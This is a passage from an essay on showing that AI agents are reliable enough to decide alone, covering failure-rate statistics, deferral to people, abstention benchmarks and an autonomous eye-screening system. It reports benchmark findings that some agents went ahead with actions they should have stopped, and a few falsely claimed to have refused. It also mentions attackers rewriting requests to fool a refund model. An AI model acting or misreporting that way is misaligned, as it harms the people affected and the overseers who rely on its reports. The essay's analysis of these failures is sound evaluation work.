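Attacks also make it less effective to send known problem requests to a clerk, because an attacker who learns which requests go to the clerk will disguise his own as another kind. Limits on what the agent can do work better against attacks. A $500 cap applies however persuasive the message is, though an attacker who can get $499 may repeat the request many times.

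### Whether reliability follows capability

The main objection to all this is that better models will be more reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues largely reject this, but their data support it more than they suggest.

The tracker's four most accurate agents also have the four highest overall reliability scores. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and reliability is about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers are also right that reliability rises slowly. From the least accurate agent to the most accurate, accuracy goes from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the reliability score goes only from 0.69 to 0.85. But the two scales measure different things, so there is no reason to expect them to rise by the same number of points.

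The formula for outcome consistency also makes progress look slower than it is. An agent scores 1 if it fails at everything or succeeds at everything, while agents in between have the most room for mixed results. The tracker's scores fit this pattern, with the least accurate agent at 0.80, the ten with accuracies between 27% and 72% at 0.55 to 0.73, and the four above 74% at 0.81 to 0.87. An agent that improves from very poor to moderate accuracy may well become less consistent, but it should become more consistent as it approaches perfect accuracy.

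For a primary decision maker, the share of tasks that an agent gets right every time is the more useful figure, and greater capability has clearly raised it. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded in all three runs on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19, even though outcome consistency rose by only 0.03.

The failure rate fell from 39.7% to 20.5% between the two models, a factor of 1.9, or 0.3 of a nine. Reaching 99.9% reliability would take about eight more improvements of the same size. Developers have been releasing models quickly, so this need not take decades. But each improvement would have to remove about half of the remaining failures, which may be the hardest to fix.

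Greater accuracy hasn't improved every kind of reliability. The most accurate agent was among the worst at telling its successes from its failures, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have deliberately trained for calibration and rule compliance, which improved, but not yet for consistency and discrimination. They can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, progress could speed up once developers start to train for those two as well.

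The objection is therefore a reasonable forecast about average failure rates, but it doesn't make today's models reliable enough for demanding work, and it is of little use for predicting the harm from attacks. A more capable model may be harder to fool, but it may also have access to more tools and accounts, which would let a successful attacker do more damage.

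## Measuring the margin

A refund model that fails on average once in 300 requests still has about a 6% chance of getting 825 in a row right. If the shop tolerates only one wrong decision in 10,000, it can't tell from such a record whether the model is good enough. The argument's fourth premise, that nobody may assume reliability that hasn't been shown, therefore depends on how much evidence it takes to show it.

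Dividing the observed failure rate by the tolerable one isn't enough, because a short record can look good by luck. A safer measure uses the upper confidence limit:

margin = upper confidence limit on the failure rate / tolerable failure rate

The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a record this good or better would occur only 5% of the time. If the margin is 1 or less, the tests have shown that the model fails rarely enough. If it is more than 1, either the model fails too often or the testers haven't run enough cases to know.

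The 95% lower limit is the rate at which a record this bad or worse would occur only 5% of the time. If this limit is above the tolerable rate, the model isn't good enough and the developer has to improve it. If the tolerable rate lies between the lower and upper limits, the model may be good enough, and more tests could settle the question.

### The rule of three

If a model fails each request with probability e, independently of the others, it has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of getting n requests right in a row. The upper limit is the value of e that makes this chance 5%:

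(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate e is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(1 − e) is almost exactly −e when e is small.

To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the shop therefore needs about 30,000 requests without an error. After 825 clean requests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.36%, which is 36 times the target. The required number of requests rises to about 46,000 at 99% confidence and falls to about 6,900 at 50%. The car industry sometimes uses the 50% level for components, according to Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

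If the model gets 8 of the 825 requests wrong, its observed failure rate is 0.97%, the upper limit is 1.75% and the margin is 175. The lower limit is 0.48%, which is 48 times the tolerable rate. Testing this model further would waste money, because the shop already knows it needs a better one.

| Record | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit | Margin | Verdict if the shop tolerates 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
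| 8 failures in 825 | 0.48% | 1.75% | 175 | Not good enough |
| 0 failures in 825 | 0 | 0.36% | 36 | Not yet shown good enough |
| 1 failure in 30,000 | 0.0002% | 0.016% | 1.6 | Not yet shown good enough |
| 0 failures in 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 1 | Just good enough |

Even one error means the shop needs many more requests to reach the same limit. It needs about 47,500 with one error on record and about 63,000 with two.

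### What counts as a trial

The rule assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. The Princeton airline benchmark has 26 usable tasks. If an agent completed each task five times without an error, and each of the 130 runs counted as a separate trial, the upper limit on its failure rate would still be 2.3%.

The real limit would be higher. If an agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, four of the five runs add no information, and 26 clean trials give a limit of about 11%. Repeats show whether an agent is consistent on those 26 tasks, but not how it would handle the thousands of other things a customer might ask.

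Failures in real use also come in clusters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for this by letting the chance that a run fails depend on whether the last one failed. The assessor also states how confident he or she is that one failure makes another more or less likely. Pan and colleagues found clusters in two years of road tests in California, where companies had to report each time a car left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Before correcting for this, Pan and colleagues found weak evidence that Waymo's rate per mile was falling by about 2% a month. After the correction, the trend could easily have been chance.

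Accounting for mileage also changes how the companies compare. Waymo reported 224 of these events and its competitor Zoox only 58, but Zoox's rate per mile was seven times as high.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby add in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that testers must draw cases at random from real use, reproduce the real surroundings, and judge every result correctly. The last condition is hard to meet when failure rates are low. If graders mistake 1 in 1,000 of the refund model's correct answers for errors, a perfect model will appear to fail 30 times in 30,000 requests. If they overlook errors, a bad model can pass.

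### Where testing alone runs out

Two papers from 1993 applied these sums to software that must almost never fail. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

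Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took failure data from an earlier experiment on six programs and assumed that each fix would keep lowering the failure rate by the same factor. One program would have reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. In one military-style command and control system, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total test time grew nearly twelvefold. They also give a simple formula for what a clean record is worth to someone who knows nothing else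 about a program. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure can give even odds that it will run for another 1,000, but only a 1% chance that it will run for another 99,000. To give even odds on a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion.

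Standards for safety-critical software have not resolved this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, while another part notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they kill no more often than that, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

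Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that the first test takes only six weeks with 10,000 cars. She concludes that regulators will have to estimate safety in other ways beforehand, and that widespread use will be the true test. A company can run the test that quickly only after it has decided to put many cars on the road, and the test was supposed to inform that decision.

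In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (2016), the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are so much more common that about a million miles would be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. This works if a driverless car's crashes are no deadlier than a person's. Bishop argues that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, but these protect less well if the cars crash in new ways, for example by failing to brake.

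The refund model is much easier to test than a car or an aircraft. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion ten-hour missions in only 1.3 years. The shop gets 1,000 requests a week, but it could run the model on 30,000 old ones in a day or two. The main constraint, which Butler and Finelli mention last, is that someone has to decide whether each answer is right. At $5 a case, checking all 30,000 would cost $150,000.

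### Getting by with fewer trials

Every method of reducing the number of trials replaces some of them with an assumption. The most formal is conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from what an assessor already believes. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains how this differs from RAND's calculation. RAND's 95% means that cars worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. To claim instead that the cars have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, an assessor needs a prior, a statement made before the tests of how likely each failure rate is.

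Few people could defend a complete prior, but an engineer may be able to defend one claim, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many priors fit that claim, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method that uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than some goal g, and let t be the tolerable rate, which is higher than g. In the least favourable case the rate is exactly g with probability θ, and otherwise just above t, where it is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the confidence that the model meets t is:

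θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

Suppose the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000 and the assessor is 80% confident that the model fails at most once in 100,000 requests. The shop then needs about 17,300 clean requests, instead of 30,000, for 95% confidence. If the assessor starts at 90%, it needs 8,300, and at 95% it needs no tests. At 50% it needs 32,700, so the prior doesn't help. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that the method could make the mileage feasible for driverless cars if confidence is already fairly high.

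For aircraft software, that confidence comes from engineers who have examined the design in detail. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that kind of understanding infeasible for machine learning. Like the National Academies committee, they would rather rely on safeguards around the learned component.

A developer's past success is weaker evidence that its next product will be reliable than it seems. If its last n products all met a target and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). They add that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. For a 90% prior that a new model fails at most once in 100,000 requests, a developer would need eight earlier models that were similar to it and known to meet that target. No such record exists for language models.

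Another shortcut is to combine two systems and multiply their failure rates. If two models each fail on 1% of requests, both should fail together once in 10,000 requests, and a few hundred trials of each would be enough to show this. But the multiplication is valid only if their failures are independent, and Littlewood and Strigini explain that they rarely are, because some inputs are hard for any system. Suppose a tenth of requests are hard, and each model fails on a tenth of those and never on the easy ones. Each model still fails 1% of the time, but even if their failures on the hard requests are independent, they fail together once in 1,000 requests, ten times as often as the multiplied rate.

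Stress testing concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause failures. Testers can feed a model corrupted data, hostile messages or unusual mixtures of cases, or make its tools fail. Suppose 2% of refund requests include a forged receipt. If the model handles 3,000 forgeries without an error, it fails on at most 0.1% of them, so forgeries add at most one error per 50,000 requests. Testers would have needed 150,000 ordinary requests to collect that many forgeries.

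However, the result covers only the 2%. The shop still has to assume that the model hardly ever fails on the other 98%, or test that separately. Mechanical engineers can make such assumptions because a bridge that holds 100 tons will also hold 50. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such continuity and no single measure of stress, so they regard stress tests as more useful for finding bugs than for estimating reliability.

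A newer method uses near misses to predict failures in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates, for each test query, the probability that the model will respond in a particular unwanted way. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but a few are larger, and the largest one grows as testers add queries. The method fits a curve to the largest probabilities and extends it to the number of queries expected in use. Each probability gives more information than a pass or fail result. For example, a model may pass every test and still have a handful of queries on which it would fail once in 1,000 attempts. This suggests that among millions of queries, some will make it fail often.

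The forecast assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the data and that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. The study tested the forecast on larger numbers of queries but not on different kinds. It suggests building the test set from past use or a small trial release. That is a reasonable way to represent queries from honest customers, but not from someone who keeps rewriting a request until the model pays.

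In silent running, a system and a person each decide every live case without seeing the other's answer, and only the person's decision takes effect. This tests the system on real cases without its errors affecting anyone. Developers of driverless cars do something similar when they work out what a car would have done if its safety driver had not taken over. Pan and colleagues warn that counting takeovers misses dangerous behaviour that the driver let pass.

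Silent running has a similar limitation at the refund desk. Investigating every disagreement between the model and the clerk won't reveal cases where both make the same mistake, so the shop also has to check some of the cases where they agree. If a careful review of 3,000 of these finds no errors, up to 0.1% of agreed cases could still be wrong, ten times the tolerable rate of 1 in 10,000. Silent running also can't show how people react to the system. Customers may change what they write once they know no clerk will read it, and other drivers may treat an empty car differently.

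Staged release accepts some of the risk to collect evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a version called bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need to fly a billion hours without a catastrophe over its lifetime, but the few aircraft in service in the first year might fly only 100,000. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if an assessor is 95% confident that the system has no faults, n hours without failure are good evidence that the next 10n will also be free of failure. So 10,000 hours of tests would justify the first year of flight, which would then help justify the second. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites work that formalizes this for driverless cars, with a limit on use at each stage.

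Without the 95% confidence, the scheme is much weaker. A company that doubles its total mileage every year has only even odds of a clean year by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, however long its clean record. Koopman has criticized bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience. His objection about the extra risk to early users applies here too, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable at every stage.

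A staged release also needs a stopping rule fixed in advance and a way to detect failures. At a refund desk, customers will complain about wrong refusals but not about refunds they weren't owed. A shop that relies on complaints could therefore miss months of overpayments by the model.

### When the evidence expires

A clean record applies only to one version of a system, used by certain people for certain tasks, and a change in any of these can invalidate it. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. Each part does what it normally does, but the documents have changed. Littlewood and Strigini write that even a repair can make a program less reliable, by any amount, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

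Frequent updates limit how much reliability live use can demonstrate. If the developer replaces the refund model every two months, each version handles about 8,700 requests. Even if a version makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate falls only to about 1 in 2,900, so the shop can't reach 1 in 10,000 from live use before the next version arrives. It could ask the developer to keep the old version available for longer, or find a way to carry evidence over from one version to the next. The 2026 paper on operational data cites methods that do this for cars, assuming that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Anyone who makes that assumption has to justify it, because an update could make the model worse.

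Stored cases reduce this work. Once people have worked out the right answers to 30,000 old requests, the shop can test each new version on them overnight. But if the developer sees the failures and trains the model to avoid them, the set is no longer a fair sample. It also becomes outdated as products, policies and fraud change.

Systems that learn while in use have no fixed version. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retained change as a repair, with its own version number and independent tests, and having a person confirm the important changes.

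### A protocol for the refund desk

Engineers present this kind of evidence in an assurance case, which states a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. Pan and colleagues recommend writing one before giving an AI system more autonomy. It should describe the system's function and operating conditions, define failure, set out the measurements, tests and monitoring, and state what would make the evidence out of date.

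1. **Describe the use.** The model will decide written refund requests in English for up to $500. The description lists the exact model version, prompt, tools and refund policy.

2. **Define failure and set the limits.** The shop tolerates wrong decisions of any kind in 1% of requests. It tolerates a serious error, paying out more than $200 that the customer isn't owed, in 1 of 10,000.

3. **Fix the sample and the pass mark before testing.** The shop draws 30,000 requests at random from last year's 52,000, with no more than one per customer. People will check every decision in 3,000 of them, and in the rest only payments over $200, since no other decision can be a serious error. To pass, the model may make at most 20 wrong decisions in the 3,000 and no serious errors in the 30,000.

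4. **Establish the right answers.** Two experienced clerks judge each case separately, without seeing the model's output, and a third settles disagreements. If 5% of decisions are payments over $200, two judgements per case at $5 each cost about $45,000 in all.

5. **Run the model once on each request.** Repeated runs on a few hundred requests can measure consistency, but they don't count as extra trials. People paid to cheat the model test it separately, and the shop reports their success rate by itself, because it depends on how hard they try.

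6. **Calculate both margins.** Suppose the model gets 14 of the 3,000 requests wrong and makes one serious error in the 30,000. For wrong decisions, the upper limit is 0.73% and the margin is 0.73, so it passes. For serious errors the margin is 1.6, so the shop hasn't shown that the model is good enough. Another 17,500 requests without a serious error would bring the margin down to 1. But if the shop decides on this extension only after seeing the result, a model that fails exactly once in 10,000 requests has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The plan should therefore allow for an extension from the start and set a stricter pass mark at each stage.

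7. **Run it silently for eight weeks.** The clerks decide about 8,000 live requests while the model decides them in the background. This is too few to confirm the limit on serious errors, but it will reveal whether the tools work and whether live requests are harder than old ones. The shop reviews every disagreement and a random sample of agreements.

8. **Release it in stages.** For ten weeks the model decides a tenth of the requests, and a clerk audits every payment over $200 the next day. The shop pauses the release at the first serious error and ends it at the second. A model that just meets the limit would make two serious errors in those 1,000 requests only about one time in 200.

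9. **Renew the evidence.** Before any new model, prompt, tool or refund policy takes effect, the shop runs the changed system on the stored requests, after correcting any answers that a new policy has altered. Every three months it replaces a quarter of those requests with recent ones, which the developer never sees.

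## Letting a system decide only some cases

The argument for a stricter threshold assumes that an organization hands over a whole task or none of it. The refund shop could instead let the model decide the requests it is likely to get right and advise the clerk on the rest. Similarly, some software signs off normal X-rays and leaves the others to radiologists.

The standard rule for dividing the cases comes from C. K. Chow. For a machine that read characters, Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) then described the best rule for rejecting cases. If p is the probability that the system gets this particular case wrong, L the cost of an error and k the cost of a referral, the system should decide the case when:

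p × L < k

If a wrong refund costs $100 and a referral costs $5, the system should decide every request on which its chance of error is below 5%. It doesn't need an exact estimate of that chance. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a referral is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The system should then decide any case on which it is more than 80% likely to be right, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

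### Sorting the cases

Researchers use the term selective prediction for letting a system decide only some cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) measures it by coverage (the share of cases the system decides) and selective risk (its error rate on those cases). A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a developer can either set a maximum error rate and have the system decide as many cases as possible, or set the share of cases it decides and make the error rate as low as possible.

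Suppose the refund model gets 50 of 1,000 requests wrong, and the shop refers the 200 with the lowest confidence ratings. If the ratings separate the model's errors from its correct decisions well, those 200 might contain 46 of the errors. The model then makes only 4 errors in the 800 requests it decides, a failure rate of 0.5%. If the ratings are unrelated to whether the model is right, the 800 would contain about 40 errors, and the failure rate would still be about 5%.

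The table adds the careful clerk, who corrects 90% of the errors she sees and spoils 1% of the right answers.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions in 1,000 | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides everything | 50 | $5.00 |
| Clerk reviews everything | 14 or 15 | $6.45 |
| Model decides 800, good discrimination | 10 | $2.01 |
| Model decides 800, no discrimination | 43 | $5.29 |

With good discrimination, the shop makes fewer mistakes than if the clerk reviewed everything, because she sees far fewer correct answers that she might wrongly change. The error rate on the requests the model decides also falls tenfold, without any improvement to the model. With no discrimination, the shop pays the clerk $1,000 to prevent about $710 of errors.

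The gain shrinks as the shop refers more requests. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's finding that, under the best rule, the slope of the curve equals the threshold. At a 5% threshold, the next 100 requests the shop refers would contain only about five errors. If the 4 remaining errors in the example are spread evenly over the 800 requests, the shop would have to refer another 400 to halve them.

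Calibration alone doesn't show which requests to refer. A model that reports 95% confidence on every request is perfectly calibrated if it gets 5% wrong, but its ratings give no reason to refer one request before another. A model that reports 70% when it is nearly always right and 60% when it is often wrong is badly calibrated, but it still separates the safer requests from the riskier ones, and the shop can find a suitable cutoff by testing it on old requests. Calibration matters when the shop applies Chow's rule to the model's own figures. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal if the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A refund desk could use one for approvals and another for denials.

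The split in the example corresponds to a discrimination score of about 88%, counting two requests in the same group as a tie. GPT-5.5 scored 72% on the airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used. There are also ways to measure a model's confidence without asking the model. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) compared six ways of scoring confidence on six open-weight models, which are smaller than the leading commercial ones. Self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree, was the best on seven of eight datasets. It scored 60% to 82% on those seven, while scores based on the probabilities the model gave to its words were mostly close to chance. However, self-consistency can't detect an error that the model makes every time.

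### When the person may be wrong too

Chow's rule treats a referral as a fixed cost, which makes sense if the person is always right or equally fallible on every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes it as training the system and the referral rule together, with an outside expert to take the referred cases. If h is the probability that the person gets the case wrong, the system should decide when:

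p × L < k + h × L

Suppose an error costs $100 and the model gets 8% of requests without an order number wrong, an expected loss of $8 per request. Referring a request to a clerk who can phone the customer costs $5, and she gets 1% of them wrong, which adds an expected loss of $1. The referral is worthwhile because its average cost of $6 is less than $8. If she got 4% wrong, a referral would cost $9 on average, and the model should decide.

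The model might be wrong on 30% of forged receipts and the clerk on 40%. The rule would then give these cases to the model, although neither is good enough. The shop needs another option, such as asking the supplier to confirm the receipt. It also needs records of what clerks decide on the same requests as the model, which silent running provides. A rule based on one clerk's errors may not suit her replacement.

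The expert can also be another AI system. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* studies agents that can hand a task to a stronger model partway through. This may reduce errors, but it doesn't add a human check.

*When the Tool Decides* (2026) found that a language model can rely on another system almost blindly. Small Qwen2.5 models classified linked items, such as research papers, with help from a specialized tool. Among the models able to use the tool, agreement with its answers rose with capability, from 60% to 98%. Where its signal was informative, a simple rule for when to consult the tool raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, while a perfect rule would have reached 93%. The simple rule reduced accuracy elsewhere, and overall accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

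### Guaranteeing an error limit

Conformal risk control chooses the referral threshold so that the error rate stays below a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, set out the method, which a shop could apply as follows. It takes n old requests with known answers and, for each possible threshold, counts those that the model would decide and get wrong. It then picks the lowest confidence threshold at which:

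(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ t

Here t is the limit, and the added 1 allows for the possibility that the next request is an error. With 999 old requests and a limit of 0.5%, the shop can accept up to four errors. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 requests, even if the model makes no errors on them. The rule of three required about 30,000 because it gives 95% confidence in one model's record. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of old requests the shop might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. A related method, learn-then-test, which *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes, controls the risk with high probability.

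The guarantee also counts errors as a share of all requests, including the referred ones. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies the method to language models' reasoning, notes that a system that always abstains would satisfy the guarantee. If the limit were 0.5%, a model that decided only ten of 1,000 requests and got five of them wrong would also satisfy it.

A tolerable failure rate normally applies to the cases the system decides. The original method can't guarantee that rate because it requires that raising the threshold never increase the loss. A higher threshold can refer a request that the model would have got right, which raises the failure rate among the cases it still decides. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to this situation by loosening the limit. How much looser the limit becomes depends on how far the threshold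 moves when one old case is left out. Angelopoulos expects the difference to be small if the model's confidence ranks cases reasonably well.

If a model's overall failure rate e is above the limit t, it must refer a minimum share of cases, however well it discriminates:

minimum share referred = (e − t) / (1 − t)

To reach a 1% error rate, the refund model must refer at least 4% of cases. In Kotte's example, a small model that gets 42% wrong when extracting names from text would have to refer at least 36% to meet a 10% limit. The best of three methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits of 20% or less. Its certificates were dependable on similar data, and only one of the 409 it issued over five random splits failed in testing.

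All of this depends on future cases resembling past ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. When Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and used it on another, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 trials. The test was harsh, since the models got at least 40% of the new cases wrong before any referrals. Adjusting the threshold as results came in helped when cases changed gradually, but not in this test.

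A monitor that was given the right answer to every case stayed within the limit in all 16 trials. Kotte also proves that if conditions can change arbitrarily, no method can guarantee this when it is given only the outcomes of the cases it decides. At a refund desk, the opposite outcomes are missing, because the clerk settles the requests the model refers but nobody checks the ones it decides. Checking all of those would remove the reason for letting the model decide.

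Hostile users weaken the guarantee further. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) accepts that strict control is generally impossible against them, and aims to keep excess errors growing more slowly than the number of cases. The average excess per case then shrinks over time, but a shop could lose a lot of money first.

A guarantee is also no more reliable than the answers used to set it. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* studies models that write database queries and finds that the reported risk depends on how testers label the queries. A wrong query can return the right result by luck, so running a query isn't a perfect test of whether it is correct.

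### Whether models know when to stop

Pan and colleagues argue that an AI system behaves reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or refers the case to a person. Tests suggest that language models often fail to do so.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One question gave a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asked for the dose without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written instruction helped models abstain. Most of the models date from 2024, and the language model that judged the answers agreed with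 human judges only 88% of the time.

A newer test of agents, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and stop on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or a conflicting record. Agents did the right thing on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have stopped on. An agent that always acted or always refused would never get both tasks in a pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%.

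Agents got an average of 28% of pairs right when evidence conflicted, the hardest case, and 67% when tools were missing, the easiest. They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. Some acted before they noticed the problem. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Some failures do more harm than others. In about 18% of the runs that called for stopping, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain that it had stopped. In 22% it went ahead, and in a few of those it also claimed to have refused. Half of the tasks called for stopping, a far larger share than in ordinary work. If 20 of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests called for stopping, an agent with these average rates would wrongly go ahead with four or five.

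Being good at tasks didn't make a model better at stopping. Newer Claude models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors by 13 percentage points, and newer Gemini models by 22, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. The test ran each task only once, and its results may not hold for models released since. A shop can also set a referral threshold itself, so that it doesn't have to rely on the agent to stop.

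### Objections to splitting the work

A confidence score can fail on the cases that most need a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the model doesn't have enough information to settle the answer, from novel ones, which are unlike its training data. Confidence scores mainly help with ambiguous cases. To catch novel ones, a developer can add a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before the model processes it. The filter doesn't detect familiar cases that are ambiguous, so a careful design uses both the filter and a confidence score.

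Neither is safe from a forger who keeps changing a receipt until the model accepts it with high confidence. The shop can refer some requests to a clerk regardless of confidence, such as all payments over $200 and a random 5% of the rest. A forger who sends 20 smaller requests then has a 64% chance that at least one reaches a clerk, though the clerk may not recognize the forgery.

Another objection is that reviewers receive only the hard cases, so they may catch fewer errors than they did on the full mix. In the worked example, the split leaves fewer errors than full review only if the clerk corrects at least 81% of the errors referred to her. If she corrects half, 28 or 29 wrong decisions remain, twice as many as with full review, although the average cost is still only $3.85 per request. But she has five times as long for each request, and more reason to stay alert, because nearly a quarter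 of the outputs she sees are wrong, whereas under full review almost all of them are right.

Clerks who no longer see ordinary requests may also forget what a genuine receipt looks like. The random referrals help with this too, as long as nobody marks them as routine. Reviewing 40 of the 800 weekly requests would cost $200. Over a year, those 40 a week would include about ten of the model's errors. If the clerks catch them, the shop could estimate how often the model fails on the requests it decides.

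## Systems already allowed to decide alone

Some organizations have let AI systems decide without a human check, mainly in medicine and driving. One developer had to meet numerical goals it had discussed with a regulator. Others largely judged for themselves when their systems were ready.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

IDx-DR checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the disease is more than mild or that the images are too poor to judge. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also reading the images.

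The software is the primary decision maker only for patients in whom it finds no disease. They go home, normally until the next yearly check, and nobody else looks at their photographs. If it finds disease, an eye specialist examines the patient before any treatment, so the software only provides decision support.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a frozen version of the software on 900 people at ten primary care clinics. The goals were to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and to clear more than 82.5% of people without it. The trial compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had wider images taken by expert photographers. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the software found 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, it detected 87.2%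 of people with the disease and cleared 90.7% of the others.

Both figures beat the goals, but the trial was too small to prove that the detection rate exceeds 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the upper limit for the miss rate is 18.2%, about 1.2 times the tolerable rate if that is set at 15%. Another 40 participants had no complete grading from the reading centre. If the software was wrong about all of them, its detection rate was 80.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues point out that even this result would have ruled out the performance they had defined in advance as inadequate.

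The software sent 581 people home, and 25 of them had the disease. It was wrong in 4.3% of the decisions that nobody checks, while Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for a failure rate of 0.1% to 0.001% in high-stakes work.

The alternative was worse, however. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have the eye examinations that doctors recommend, so without the software many patients would have had no examination. Abràmoff and colleagues also cite studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Most of the cases the software missed were mild. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose sight was in danger according to the reading centre's photographs. Someone with a milder case has another chance of being diagnosed at the next yearly check, though the software may well miss the disease in the same eye again.

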